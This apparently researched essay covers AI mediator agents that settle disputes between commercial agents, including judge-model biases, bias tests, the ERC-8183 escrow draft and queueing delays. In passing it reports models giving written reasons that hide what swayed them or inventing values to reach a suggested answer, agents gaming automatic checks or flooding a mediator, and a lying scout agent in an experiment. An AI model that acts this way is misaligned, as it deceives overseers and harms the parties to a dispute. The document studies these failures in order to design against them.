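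In tests of the design, the median time from a full batch to a final blockchain entry stayed below 174 milliseconds. This excludes the time needed to fill the batch, so a record on a quiet system could wait much longer for protection.

A Merkle proof shows that a record has not changed since the system sealed the batch but, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, not that the record was true. In the $428 escrow case, the seller agent could have signed its false statement about the postcode. The signature would still have been useful because the seller could not later have denied making the statement.

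The proof doesn't show that the batch was complete either. Hu and colleagues penalise agents that fail to submit records, but whoever collects the records could drop an awkward one before sealing the batch. This would be harder if several organisations ran the collection together.

The blockchain does not prove that the judgement is correct. In the translation dispute, it could confirm which file the seller delivered but not whether "Quick-Fit" was a brand name. The program on the blockchain checks that a penalty came with authentic evidence and a valid signature, so a ruling that misreads authentic evidence can still pass. Hu and colleagues leave ways of verifying the off-chain computation to future work. Even those would prove only that a particular model had produced the ruling, which could still be wrong.

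Their experiments measured speed and the detection of attacks such as collusion and impersonation. On detection, the design scored about 15% better than one existing detector and 17% better than another. The experiments did not measure how often the arbitration reached the right result. An operator could sensibly adopt the signed records and Merkle trees without letting the blockchain carry out penalties automatically.

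### Agents from different organisations

A market operator can impose one set of rules on everyone, but companies whose agents deal with each other directly have to agree on the rules themselves. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that each principal may insist that its own agent acted correctly, leaving nobody able to put things right. They propose clauses that settle in advance how the parties will resolve such a dispute. For high-value commitments, the clauses should name the arbitrators, set the standard of evidence and allow a period for cancellation. Reid and colleagues concede that this works "only at human speed".

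Reid and colleagues also want companies to agree on what words like "delivery" mean and to sign the records of their own agents' actions in a shared log. One of their examples shows why the clauses need detail. A company gives its purchasing agent a $20,000 limit by mistake and later corrects it to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only when negotiations began, so it closes a deal above the new limit. In their example, the company would have to use the marketplace's dispute process.

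A signed log would show the order of events, but somebody would still have to decide whether the deal binds the company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about today's technical protocols, which can show that an agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible. A good clause would settle this in advance, for instance by binding the buyer unless the seller knew, or could easily have checked, that the limit had changed.

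The parties may also disagree about which terms they accepted. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, from June 2026, presents an open standard for proving this. Before an agent pays, it retrieves the terms and compares their hash with the one quoted for the transaction. If the hashes match, the agent pays, the hash goes into the payment record and each side keeps a copy of the terms. Either side can later recompute the hash from its copy, so neither has to trust the other's records.

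The terms can specify how and where the parties will settle disputes. The draft specification of the Legal Context Protocol treats acceptance by both sides as a choice of forum and governing law, which US courts generally enforce if the clause is fair and clearly communicated. The protocol also allows a dispute clause to have its own hash, so an agent can confirm that the clause matches a known standard one without interpreting it.

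The standard discussed in the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* leaves the content of the terms to the parties, so it does not supply rules of decision. The Association says the standard also does not make an agreement enforceable, fix model mistakes or settle whether an agent had authority to act. It would prove which terms a purchasing agent accepted, but not whether the agent had authority to accept them.

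Arbitration between companies would rarely make sense for a $40 job. For cheap, frequent transactions, the Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, the advisory part of the draft that covers disputes, offers the alternative of using software to compare what was promised with what was delivered, before or around payment.

### The risk that parties game published rules

A seller that knows an automatic check counts English words can pass it by delivering Spanish nonsense. Agents look for measures that favour them, as the Rust agent did when it proposed a performance contest it expected to win. Stone also expects parties to mislabel their claims to get the automatic process instead of an arbitrator, for example by presenting a complaint about quality as a broken signature.

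Keeping all the rules secret would be worse. A seller with thousands of disputes could work out the rules from their outcomes, while a new seller could not. Honest sellers would also not know what to fix. Arunkumar V accepts that giving every reason for a refusal can help an attacker probe a computer system's access rules, but argues that people refused benefits should get every reason.

Some secrecy is still justified. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the exact conditions that trigger automatic limits on a shared resource, so that agents can't stay just below them. The operator should publish what the parties must do but withhold details of how it detects cheating. The invented market could require complete, accurate Spanish and announce that the mediator agent checks 20 random pages, without revealing which ones. Stone similarly picks arbitrators by a random method whose result nobody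 can predict but anyone can verify afterwards.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the ruling

There is good evidence that a model's written reasons can leave out what influenced its answer. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), adding one sentence about religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan application, though the financial details were identical. The model did not cite religion as a reason. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews similar cases, including one in which a model worked backwards from a suggested answer, inventing an intermediate value that would lead to it.

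Legal texts in a model's training data may make this harder to spot. *Judge AI* (2026), a comparison of GPT with human judges on a single case, raises the possibility that a model learns "the official story of judging" from these texts rather than how judges really decide. The model's rulings could then read like careful legal reasoning no matter how it reached them.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested a partial remedy. They had five small open models compare pairs of summaries, mostly two paraphrases by the same model. The models first saw false labels for who had written each summary, and then the true ones. When the models gave only a verdict and an explanation, they changed 76–85% of their verdicts after the labels changed, even though the summaries stayed the same.

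The remedy was to make the judge write notes with quotations from the texts before giving a verdict. It could not edit the notes afterwards and had to score the summaries from them alone. The share of changed verdicts fell to 5–22%. Padding one summary or making it sound more confident shifted verdicts towards it by at most 2 percentage points, compared with 4–11 points when the judge gave its verdict directly.

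Giving the judge a list of criteria without locking its notes increased those shifts to 8–14 points. An operator should not assume that written rules will make a mediator agent harder to sway, and should also have the agent record its findings, with quotations, before it considers who wins.

Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and larger models might behave differently. Ties may explain some of the improvement. With the labels hidden, judges with locked notes declared a tie for 82–94% of near-identical pairs, while judges that gave a direct verdict almost never did. Ties can't explain all of it, because judges with criteria but no locked notes declared them for about 71–84% of pairs and still changed 76–82% of their verdicts when the labels changed. A mediator agent can't leave $40 in escrow forever when the evidence is balanced, but it can settle a tie by ruling against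 the party that bears the burden of proof.

Reasons are still worth recording even if they did not produce the ruling. If the mediator agent cites an English sentence on page 17, a reviewer can check it. Such checks work less well when the evidence supports either result. In cases like the three Quick-Fit pages, a biased mediator agent could always rule against sellers that use one company's model and give a plausible reason each time. No single record would reveal the pattern. But if the record includes the full evidence, the model version and the prompt, the operator can rerun the case with only the seller's identity changed to see whether the ruling changes.

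## Testing a mediator agent for bias

Rerunning a case with one detail changed is also the basic test for bias. A mediator agent is biased if its ruling changes with something that should not matter. In the translation dispute, the ruling should depend on the wording of the order and the contents of the 60 pages, not on which company built the seller's model or which side's statement reaches the mediator first.

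With this definition, an operator can find bias without knowing who deserved to win. Errors that affect every seller equally don't count as bias.

### Favouring its own kind

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output or that of closely related models. In 2023, researchers who had language models debate each other warned that a judge model may favour models similar to itself. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models could recognise their own summaries and tended to prefer them.

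Early measurements of self-preference were hard to interpret because a model can prefer its own answer when that answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a model whose answers are always better than a much weaker rival's can prefer its own every time and be right.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided much of this problem. Eight models each answered 620 medical questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written which. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 places closer to the top than the other models did. All eight ranked their own answers higher, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol).

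Counting how often each model preferred its own answers would have been a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the other models mostly ranked its answers first too. The two Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers highly, but still ranked them higher than the other models did.

The comparison controls for the quality of the answer but not for the judge's opinions. A model that rates one drug as the best treatment will recommend it and then score that recommendation highly. Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting physicians' rankings, so we can't tell from the data whether the model or the other seven judged better. Something similar could easily happen in a dispute over a vague order. A seller agent that runs on the same model as the mediator has probably interpreted the order the same way, and may win for that reason.

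Models also benefit when the judge comes from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge answers, with no model judging its own answers. Each family's judge supported that family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

Familiarity is the suspected cause of judges' bias towards their own model family. Language models work by predicting the next piece of text, and text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, piece by piece, as text from other families. Accounting for this shrank the family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues caution that this does not prove familiarity caused the effect. Familiarity is probably not the whole explanation, because in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured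 their own code among the outputs most predictable to them, and the effect was stronger when they recognised the code as theirs.

Other studies have found little or no self-preference. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, cites one that gave 20 judges pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Another found that only about half of previously reported cases of self-preference held up under a stricter comparison. An operator therefore has to measure its mediator agent's self-preference, because it can't look up the size or even the direction.

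### Preferring AI-written statements

A model's preference for AI writing in general may matter more than its preference for its own writing. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. In the data behind the version published in 2025, which Żatuchin re-analysed, five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77–95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

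Żatuchin then checked whether each model especially preferred its own text. The own-model advantage was 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and an advantage of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. The models seem to have had the same preferences. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but he worked from public data.

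This result may be consistent with the medical one, because a model may favour its own answers mainly when they contain its own opinions. Both descriptions of a product were based on the same facts, while two medical answers could recommend different treatments.

The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing a product description differs from ruling on a dispute. Still, a buyer who writes her own complaint might be at a disadvantage against a seller agent's polished reply, and using another company's model as the mediator would not help her.

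### The order of the statements

Order effects are large and easy to measure. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner. Swapping the order reversed the choice in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, found the same problem in legal disputes. They tested 20 model set-ups on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had split. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed 11% of rulings with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% with GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting.

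With GPT-5-nano, the order in which the parties were presented changed more than half of the rulings. Some changes favoured the first party and others the second, and the two effects cancelled out, so the party presented first won 51% of the time. An operator auditing a mediator agent would miss this bias by counting only how often the first party wins.

Some reversals are random, because a model can give different answers to identical input. Suppose a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability *p* each time, regardless of order. The probability that it reverses itself, picking each answer once, is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. In the tests by Awuni and colleagues, the judge from the Gemma family reversed 78.8% of the time, so the order must have affected its choices.

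A simpler check is to rerun some cases without changing anything. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that grade edited images, one judge reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order changed and 10.5% when the cases were rerun unchanged.

A reversal is also a sign that the mediator's verdict in that particular case may be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the judges' first verdicts matched the reference answer 60–69% of the time on pairs where order made no difference, but only 47–51% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs where it did.

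### Length, confidence and skill

Longer submissions tend to do better. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking. Longer answers may deserve this because they can cover more. But Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which long answers kept their high scores after the researchers paired them with unrelated questions, possibly because long text is harder for a judge to check.

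The evidence on confident wording is thinner, though the small models that Tapwal and colleagues tested did lean towards the more confident summary.

It is harder to say how much skilful argument should count. Suttle and Lillis had four models write arguments for both sides of each appeal, then paired the models as opponents at random. If advocacy skill made no difference, each model would win half its cases. On average, the more successful advocate in each pairing won roughly 58–70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairing, that figure ranged from 63% to just over 90%.

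Part of this is desirable, because a mediator agent should respond to a good point. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate substance from style by giving an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case. This advocate usually beat a copy of itself that had no summary, but only by a little. In the agent market, a principal who pays for a better model would presumably win more disputes with the same evidence. The operator can reduce this advantage by having both sides fill in the same short form, with a word limit and a space for each piece of evidence.

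Hearing one side alone is much riskier. Suttle and Lillis had the models decide each appeal without any arguments, then showed them an argument for the side they had ruled against. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7–11% of its decisions, but Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode changed 93% of its decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a large thinking budget, changed 11% when the conversation left out its earlier decision and 55% when the conversation included it. A mediator agent therefore should not let the losing side reply to a draft ruling unopposed.

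### Reputation and stated authority

A mediator agent may give a seller the benefit of the doubt on the 60 pages because the seller has 10,000 good reviews, or because the seller's agent introduces itself as a "certified translation partner". Neither shows whether page 17 is in English. This bias probably arises because models have learned from human writing to link status with credibility.

The nearest evidence comes from simulated juries. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study in which GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided sexual assault cases. The models were more consistent than human jurors and slower to convict, but they reproduced some human biases. They judged White defendants more harshly and expressed stronger belief in guilt when the assault was reported sooner. According to *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, a manuscript of the same study, the researchers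 also varied the defendant's social status.

These models are older, and a defendant's race is very different from a seller's rating. Labels can matter, though, as Tapwal and colleagues found with false author labels. Żatuchin also cites work by Chae and colleagues in which labelling a text as the judge's own shifted its score, regardless of who wrote it.

### Spotting a false witness

Even an unbiased mediator agent has to decide whom to believe. Anthropic tested this by giving a listener agent 10 to 15 decisions to make, such as which of two routes to take. The listener could not see the routes and relied on four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

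Anthropic compared each model with two simple strategies. One trusted every scout and averaged their reports. The other ignored a scout as soon as its contradictions with two others showed that it was lying. Newer models came closer to the better strategy. As the liar lied more often, accuracy on route decisions stayed near 85% with Mythos 5 but fell to about 62% with the Sonnet models.

A mediator agent's job is harder in some ways. It usually hears from two parties, both with money at stake, and makes only one decision, so it can't learn over time who lies. If the buyer and seller agents contradict each other, there is no third scout to break the tie. The operator can provide a third source by giving the mediator agent the market's own records, like the one that contradicted the seller in the $428 escrow case.

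The operator can also warn the mediator agent that parties may lie. Anthropic deliberately left this out of its experiment, so the experiment did not measure how much the warning helps. Anthropic concluded that its models understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but that they did not act on this without prompting.

### Ninety-nine real disputes

Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports the closest test to a working mediator agent, which used disputes that people had already decided. The disputes came from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange whose customers complain about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Lemon sends some of these complaints to Kleros, an online arbitration service, where a randomly selected panel of jurors rules for the customer or the company.

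Federico Ast, the head of Kleros, and colleagues gave 99 of these cases to language models, each acting as a juror. The models got the same instructions, process and decision rules as the human jurors.

| Model | Rulings for the customer | Rulings for the company |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

A customer's chances depended heavily on the model. Opus 4.7 ruled for customers nearly five times as often as ChatGPT 5.5, and its number of customer wins was closer to the human jurors'. Most of the difference disappeared with the next version, Opus 4.8. The two versions of Opus agreed on 88 of the 99 cases, but ten of the 11 rulings that changed switched from favouring the customer to favouring the company.

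In one of these cases, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and pointed out that Lemon had produced no authentication records for the payment. Opus 4.7 treated this as strong evidence of fraud. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim and had not done so. It also read unclear contract terms in Lemon's favour.

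Neither reading is absurd, and a clear rule on the burden of proof might have prevented much of the disagreement. The market's rules require a buyer to prove a defect, but a buyer can hardly prove that an authentication record doesn't exist. An operator that leaves such points open lets the model supplier decide them, and the supplier can change the answer with an update.

Models often disagree in contested cases. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), 20 models played jurors with different profiles in 500 criminal cases, written so that the right charge was debatable. The simulated jurors were unanimous in only three cases.

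### What agreement with jurors can show

Ast and colleagues compared overall totals and did not publish how often each model agreed with the jurors case by case. Similar totals could hide many disagreements. For example, Opus 4.7 ruled for 14 customers. If the jurors had also ruled for 14 customers, but all different ones, the model would have disagreed with them in 28 of the 99 cases.

A case-by-case agreement rate could also mislead. If jurors ruled for the company in 85 cases, a program that always ruled for the company would match their rulings 86% of the time without reading anything. The operator should measure agreement separately for cases customers won and cases they lost.

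The jurors may also be wrong. According to *Accord* (2026), a proposal for a rival system, Kleros jurors deposit tokens, and those who vote with the majority earn fees and the deposits of those who don't. This rewards honest work if each juror expects the others to find the truth, but in a close case it rewards guessing how most jurors will vote. A model that agrees with the jurors may be matching their guesses about each other.

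A related service, UMA, settles disputed prediction markets by a vote of its token holders. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that advanced models with access to public information closely matched UMA's final results. But *Accord* reports that in March 2025 a single actor with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market. A model that ruled correctly on that market would have been counted as disagreeing with UMA.

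More careful human judges do not fully solve the problem. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), agreement among people who rated the outcomes of mediations ranged from 0.34 to 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Professional judges also sometimes depart from the law on purpose. *Judge AI* repeated with GPT an experiment that varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how strong the precedent was. Human judges were more willing than GPT to set aside a precedent that led to a result they thought wrong. An operator has to decide whether its mediator agent should do the same.

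High agreement with jurors is still good evidence that a mediator agent reads files competently and doesn't heavily favour one side. ChatGPT's three rulings for customers would be a good reason to investigate. But if the jurors share a bias, a model that copies it will pass the test, so the operator also needs a test that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict.

### A paired test

Suppose an operator takes 200 old disputes. In each, one side's agent runs on the same model family as the mediator agent, and the other side's does not. The mediator agent judges every dispute twice. For the second run, the operator swaps the two sides' names, model labels and trading records but leaves the evidence, the arguments and their order unchanged.

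| Result over the two runs | Disputes |
|---|---|
| The same side wins both times, whatever its label | 176 |
| Whichever side carries the mediator's own family label wins | 18 |
| Whichever side carries the other label wins | 6 |

In 24 disputes, the ruling followed identity instead of the facts. A sign test measures how likely chance alone is to produce a split at least as uneven as the 18 to 6 in favour of the mediator's own family. If the mediator agent had no lean towards either family, each of the 24 rulings would be like a coin toss. Of the 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible sequences of 24 tosses, 190,051 contain at least 18 heads, which gives a probability of 0.0113. An equally uneven split against the mediator's own family would have been just as unlikely, so the two-sided test doubles this to about 0.023.

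Published tests of judge models use the same method. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29 (p = 0.458), which is compatible with chance.

The operator can reasonably conclude that the labels are pushing some rulings towards the mediator's own family. The 0.023 means that an unbiased mediator would produce a split this uneven about once in 43 tests, not that there is a 97.7% chance that this mediator is biased.

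Over all 400 rulings, the side with the mediator's family label won 212 times, or 53%, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased mediator. If all of the invented market's 1,000 daily disputes set that family against another, its members would win about 30 more cases a day than they would under an unbiased mediator. This estimate is rough because only 24 disputes were informative, and the true share of such disputes that favour the family could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 90%.

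The result is also fragile, since a split of 17 to 7 would have given a p-value of 0.064, which most researchers would not count as significant. An operator that ran five such tests, one for each form of bias, should require a p-value of about 0.01 from each, because running more tests makes a false positive more likely. By that standard, 0.023 is a reason to repeat the test with several hundred new disputes before replacing the mediator agent.

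The operator should also run the 200 disputes again with nothing swapped. If 20 rulings change anyway, most of the 24 changes are probably noise. Noise should favour each side about equally, so it would not explain the lean, but it would show that the mediator agent is unreliable for everyone.

This test checks only whether rulings are consistent, so the 176 stable rulings could all be wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that model judges rated legal reasoning consistently but agreed only weakly with human experts. The test would also miss a bias towards companies over customers, like the one in the Kleros cases, because the swap does not change which party is the buyer and which is the seller.

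A more serious limitation is that the test covers only the labels. The models in the medical study favoured their own answers even when the names were hidden, so a mediator agent could pass the label test and still favour its own family's writing. To catch this, the operator can give one model from each family the same list of facts, have each write one side's statement, and then repeat the test with the models' sides swapped. The sign test works the same way here.

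The same test can also compare two versions of a mediator agent. Between the two Claude versions, ten of the 11 changed rulings moved towards the company, which gives a p-value of 0.012. The shift was therefore unlikely to be random variation between runs.

### What the remedies can fix

**Hiding identities** is easy and removes any effect of names, ratings and titles, but it does very little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges who had written each answer, the average bias was 1.15 places, slightly less than the 1.24 on the same questions with the names hidden. Rewriting both sides' statements in one neutral style addresses the cause more directly, and in a study that Żatuchin cites it cut self-preference by a third to a half. The rewriting model could drop an important detail, so the mediator agent should be able to check the originals.

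Hiding a seller's record also hides some relevant information, because past fraud may bear on an accusation of fraud. But a person should decide such accusations anyway, and past fraud doesn't help settle how many pages are in English.

**Judging each case in both orders** doubles the cost, which matters little when a ruling costs almost nothing. If the two rulings match, the market's operator can apply them. If they differ, the mediator agent has not really decided the case, and averaging the two only produces a tie. The operator can then send the dispute to a person if enough money is at stake, and otherwise rule against the side with the burden of proof. Matching rulings can still share another bias. Awuni and colleagues measured a family effect about three times as large among the pairs where order made no difference as in the full set, though the judges left in the smaller set were not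 a balanced sample.

**Choosing a mediator agent from another family** deals with self-preference most directly, but it needs a family that neither side uses. Where three companies supply most of the models, this may mean choosing a mediator agent separately for each dispute. Rotating among families would spread favouritism across them without removing it. Choosing another family also doesn't address biases that all the families share, such as favouring AI-written text, or correlated errors, where several models tend to make mistakes on the same cases. The Kleros cases suggest another drawback, which is that changing the family can also change how often customers win.

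Parties may also try to manipulate the mediator agent through their submissions, and none of these remedies reliably prevents that.

An operator should keep the exact model version fixed between tests and rerun all the tests before accepting an update. It should also publish the results, because it has interests of its own. As Wolters Kluwer points out, a company that knows which model version favours it has a strong incentive to write that version into its contracts. A market that earns more from large sellers than from occasional buyers would have a similar incentive to favour the sellers.

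## Preventing a bottleneck and lasting power in one mediator

A mediator agent that passes every test for bias can still do harm if the whole market has to wait for it and nobody can replace it. A recent proposal for paying agents nevertheless gives one decision-maker the last word, which is tempting because it is simple and cheap.

### One final decision-maker in ERC-8183

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for agents to pay each other through a smart contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that holds money and moves it under fixed rules. Each job has a client that pays, a provider that does the work and an evaluator that decides whether the provider gets the money. The client names the evaluator and sets a deadline when it creates the job.

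| State of the job | Who can act | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Client and provider | They agree on a price, then the client pays into escrow or cancels |
| Funded | Provider and evaluator | The provider submits work, or the evaluator rejects the job |
| Submitted | Evaluator only | The evaluator completes the job, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client |
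| Completed, Rejected or Expired | Nobody | Nothing, because these states are final |

If the deadline passes while a job is Funded or Submitted, anyone can trigger a refund to the client, and the job becomes Expired.

In the translation dispute, the buyer agent would put $40 into escrow and the seller agent would submit the file. With a neutral evaluator, neither side could take the money out before the deadline, which protects the seller from a buyer who withdraws after work has started. But the evaluator could only release the whole $40, less any fee, or refund all of it. It could not order the $1.50 refund that the invented market's rules allow, or send 15 pages back to be redone. A proposed change to the project's code, *feat* (yongqjn, 2026), would add part payments, but only before the seller submits the finished work.

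The evaluator can attach a hash of its reasons but doesn't have to, so a seller that loses may get no explanation. The seller also can't appeal, since the draft's security considerations state, "No dispute resolution or arbitration; reject/expire is final." They also warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject whatever it likes, and suggest using reputation or staking for valuable jobs. Staking means that the evaluator locks up a deposit and loses it for bad conduct, but the draft doesn't assign anyone to judge that conduct.

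The client may also name itself as evaluator. A dishonest buyer can then receive good work, reject it and take its money back.

Hooks, optional extra programs that run before and after most steps and can block them, pose a less obvious danger. The client chooses the hook, so it could pick one that blocks payment, then wait for the deadline and receive a refund, which hooks can't block. The draft advises clients to check hooks for faults, but in this case the provider needs to check. The draft's sample code reduces this risk by accepting only hooks that an administrator has approved.

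That administrator also has a good deal of power, because it can replace the contract's code and change the fees on jobs already under way. The sample code pays the evaluator's fee only when it approves the work, which gives the evaluator a reason to approve bad work. An operator that borrows this design should pay the same fee for either ruling.

### Objections from developers

In a public thread about the draft, *ERC-8183* (2026), a developer asked early on why a satisfied client can't simply release the money. The answer was that it can if it is also the evaluator. This works poorly for a buyer and seller who want a neutral evaluator, because every job then has to pass through that evaluator even when nobody is complaining. Another developer argued that payment should go through by default, since disputes should be rare in a healthy economy. This seems right, and it would remove most of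 the evaluator's work.

A second objection was that rejection should not be final, because a small revision might fix the work. One of the proposal's defenders replied in *ERC-8183* that the provider can get feedback and revise before submitting, so submission means "this is my best work". That is a fair answer when the provider is at fault, but it doesn't help when the evaluator is at fault.

*ERC-8183* describes a trial job that showed the problem. An evaluator's software failed to read the provider's address, looked up an empty one, got an error and rejected the job as a precaution. Its developer fixed the fault and asked whether the job could be reset, but the rejection was final. The corrected software also rejected the job, but if it had approved the work, the original rejection would still have stood.

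The draft lets operators avoid relying on a single decision-maker, because the evaluator can be a smart contract. The contract could count votes from several agents. *ERC-8033* (Parikh and Ross, 2025), for example, proposes a standard for councils of agents that answer questions together. Or the contract could pay the seller as soon as the buyer approves and call in a mediator agent only if the buyer objects. An operator could therefore keep ERC-8183's simple escrow and build a better decision process around it.

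However, a vote doesn't make a wrong decision easier to reverse. One platform described in the thread sends disagreements to a panel of AI agents whose verdicts no human can override.

### How delay builds up

Suppose the invented market's mediator agent takes one minute per ruling on average, so it can make 60 rulings an hour. The market's 1,000 disputes a day come to about 42 an hour, which leaves the mediator idle almost a third of the time. In a simple queue, the mean time from filing a dispute to getting a ruling is

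mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both rates per hour. Here that is 1/(60 − 41.7) of an hour, or about 3.3 minutes. If disputes rise to 57 an hour, the mean becomes 1/3 of an hour, or 20 minutes. A 37% rise in disputes has made the delay six times as long. At 59 an hour the mean is a full hour, and at 60 or more the queue grows without limit.

The formula assumes that a single mediator handles disputes one at a time, in order of arrival, and that nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes that disputes arrive independently at a steady average rate and that ruling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. The result is a long-run average, so some parties wait much longer. At 57 disputes an hour, one in 20 takes more than an hour to resolve.

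Real disputes probably come in bursts, because one faulty update to a popular seller agent could produce hundreds of complaints within minutes. Delays would then be longer than the formula predicts for the same number of disputes per day.

An operator can run a second copy of a language model much more easily than it can hire a second judge, so computing capacity is the easiest part of the bottleneck to fix. With two copies taking cases from one queue, the mean time per dispute at 57 disputes an hour falls from 20 minutes to about 1.3. But the copies would have identical biases, and a phrase that manipulates one copy's ruling would also work on the other.

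Which cases reach the mediator matters more. If one job in 20 in the invented market leads to a dispute, 1,000 disputes a day mean 20,000 jobs a day. An evaluator that had to approve every job would face about 833 an hour, and the operator would need 14 copies of it to keep up. If satisfied buyers release the money themselves, only the disputes need a decision, which is about 42 an hour.

### Outages and default outcomes

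Parties still face delays after a mediator recovers from an outage. If the invented market's mediator agent goes down for six hours, 250 disputes pile up. When it comes back, it also has to handle new disputes, so it can clear only about 18 old ones an hour and needs nearly 14 hours to clear the backlog. A second copy would cut that to a little over three hours, if both copies came back.

Even the small trials of ERC-8183 had outages. One evaluator stopped checking for work after a server error, and its developer had to restart it. *ERC-8183* describes another evaluator that could still judge work but could not issue rulings, because its developers could not use the account they had registered for that purpose. Running more copies would not have solved the second problem, because every copy would have needed the same account.

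One developer suggested separating the judgement from its execution. The evaluator would post its decision to a smart contract, and anyone could then trigger the contract to carry it out. The evaluator would need to be online only at some point before the deadline, not when somebody wanted the money. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't help if the evaluator never reaches a decision.

The system needs a default way to settle the payment when no ruling arrives. ERC-8183 refunds the client, so an outage favours buyers. In the invented market, a buyer that had already received the translated pages would keep them and get $40 back. A buyer agent might even flood the mediator with complaints to cause the delay.

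Paying the seller by default would be no better, because sellers could deliver rubbish during an outage. Holding the money favours whichever side can wait longer. No default is neutral, so the operator should choose one that doesn't reward the party best able to cause the delay.

ERC-8183 sets one deadline for both the provider's work and the evaluator's ruling, so a provider that submits a minute before the deadline leaves the evaluator a minute to decide. The sample code accepts deadlines as little as five minutes after the client creates the job. It also lets the evaluator approve work after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund, so the result can depend on who acts first.

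A developer proposes in *ERC-8183* that payment software refuse to fund any job due within a day. The project's later *base contracts* give the evaluator an extra hour to rule on submitted work before anyone can force a refund. That is enough time if the mediator is slow, but not if it is offline for six hours.

An operator would do better to set separate deadlines for the work and the ruling. If the seller misses the first, the buyer gets a refund. If the mediator agent misses the second, the money should stay in escrow while a standby mediator takes the case, because the delay isn't the seller's fault. Stone's draft recommends much the same for late arbitrators. The market can also release any money that isn't in dispute. In the translation dispute, it could pay the seller $34 at once and hold back only the $6 for the disputed pages.

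If the standby fails too, the operator could refund the buyer and pay the seller from its own funds. For 250 disputes of $40 each, this would cost at most $10,000, and it would give the operator a strong reason to prevent outages. The operator would need to cap these payouts, because a buyer and a seller working together could stage disputes during an outage and collect both the refund and the payment.

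The mediator agent should also be able to decline a case. In one trial job, an evaluator approved work even though its own confidence reading was "insufficient". *ERC-8183* points out that the evaluator had no way to report that it could not assess the job. It had to give a verdict or let the job expire and lose part of its deposit. A developer suggested letting evaluators abstain. The operator would have to track how often each mediator abstained, because a mediator could otherwise decline every hard case.

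### Who appoints the mediator

Whoever picks the mediator agent has a lot of influence over its rulings, even without contacting it. The main ways of picking one have different weaknesses.

| Method | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The operator appoints | Every trader gets the same mediator | The operator may favour its best customers |
| One party appoints | It is quick | That party picks a friend, or itself |
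| Both parties agree | Each can refuse a mediator it distrusts | One side can stall, and frequent traders know the mediators better |
| Random draw | Nobody can choose a friend for a particular case | Results depend on luck |
| Rotation | No mediator stays in place for long | A party that knows the schedule can time its dispute |
| Vote | Traders can remove a bad mediator | A majority can pick one that favours it |

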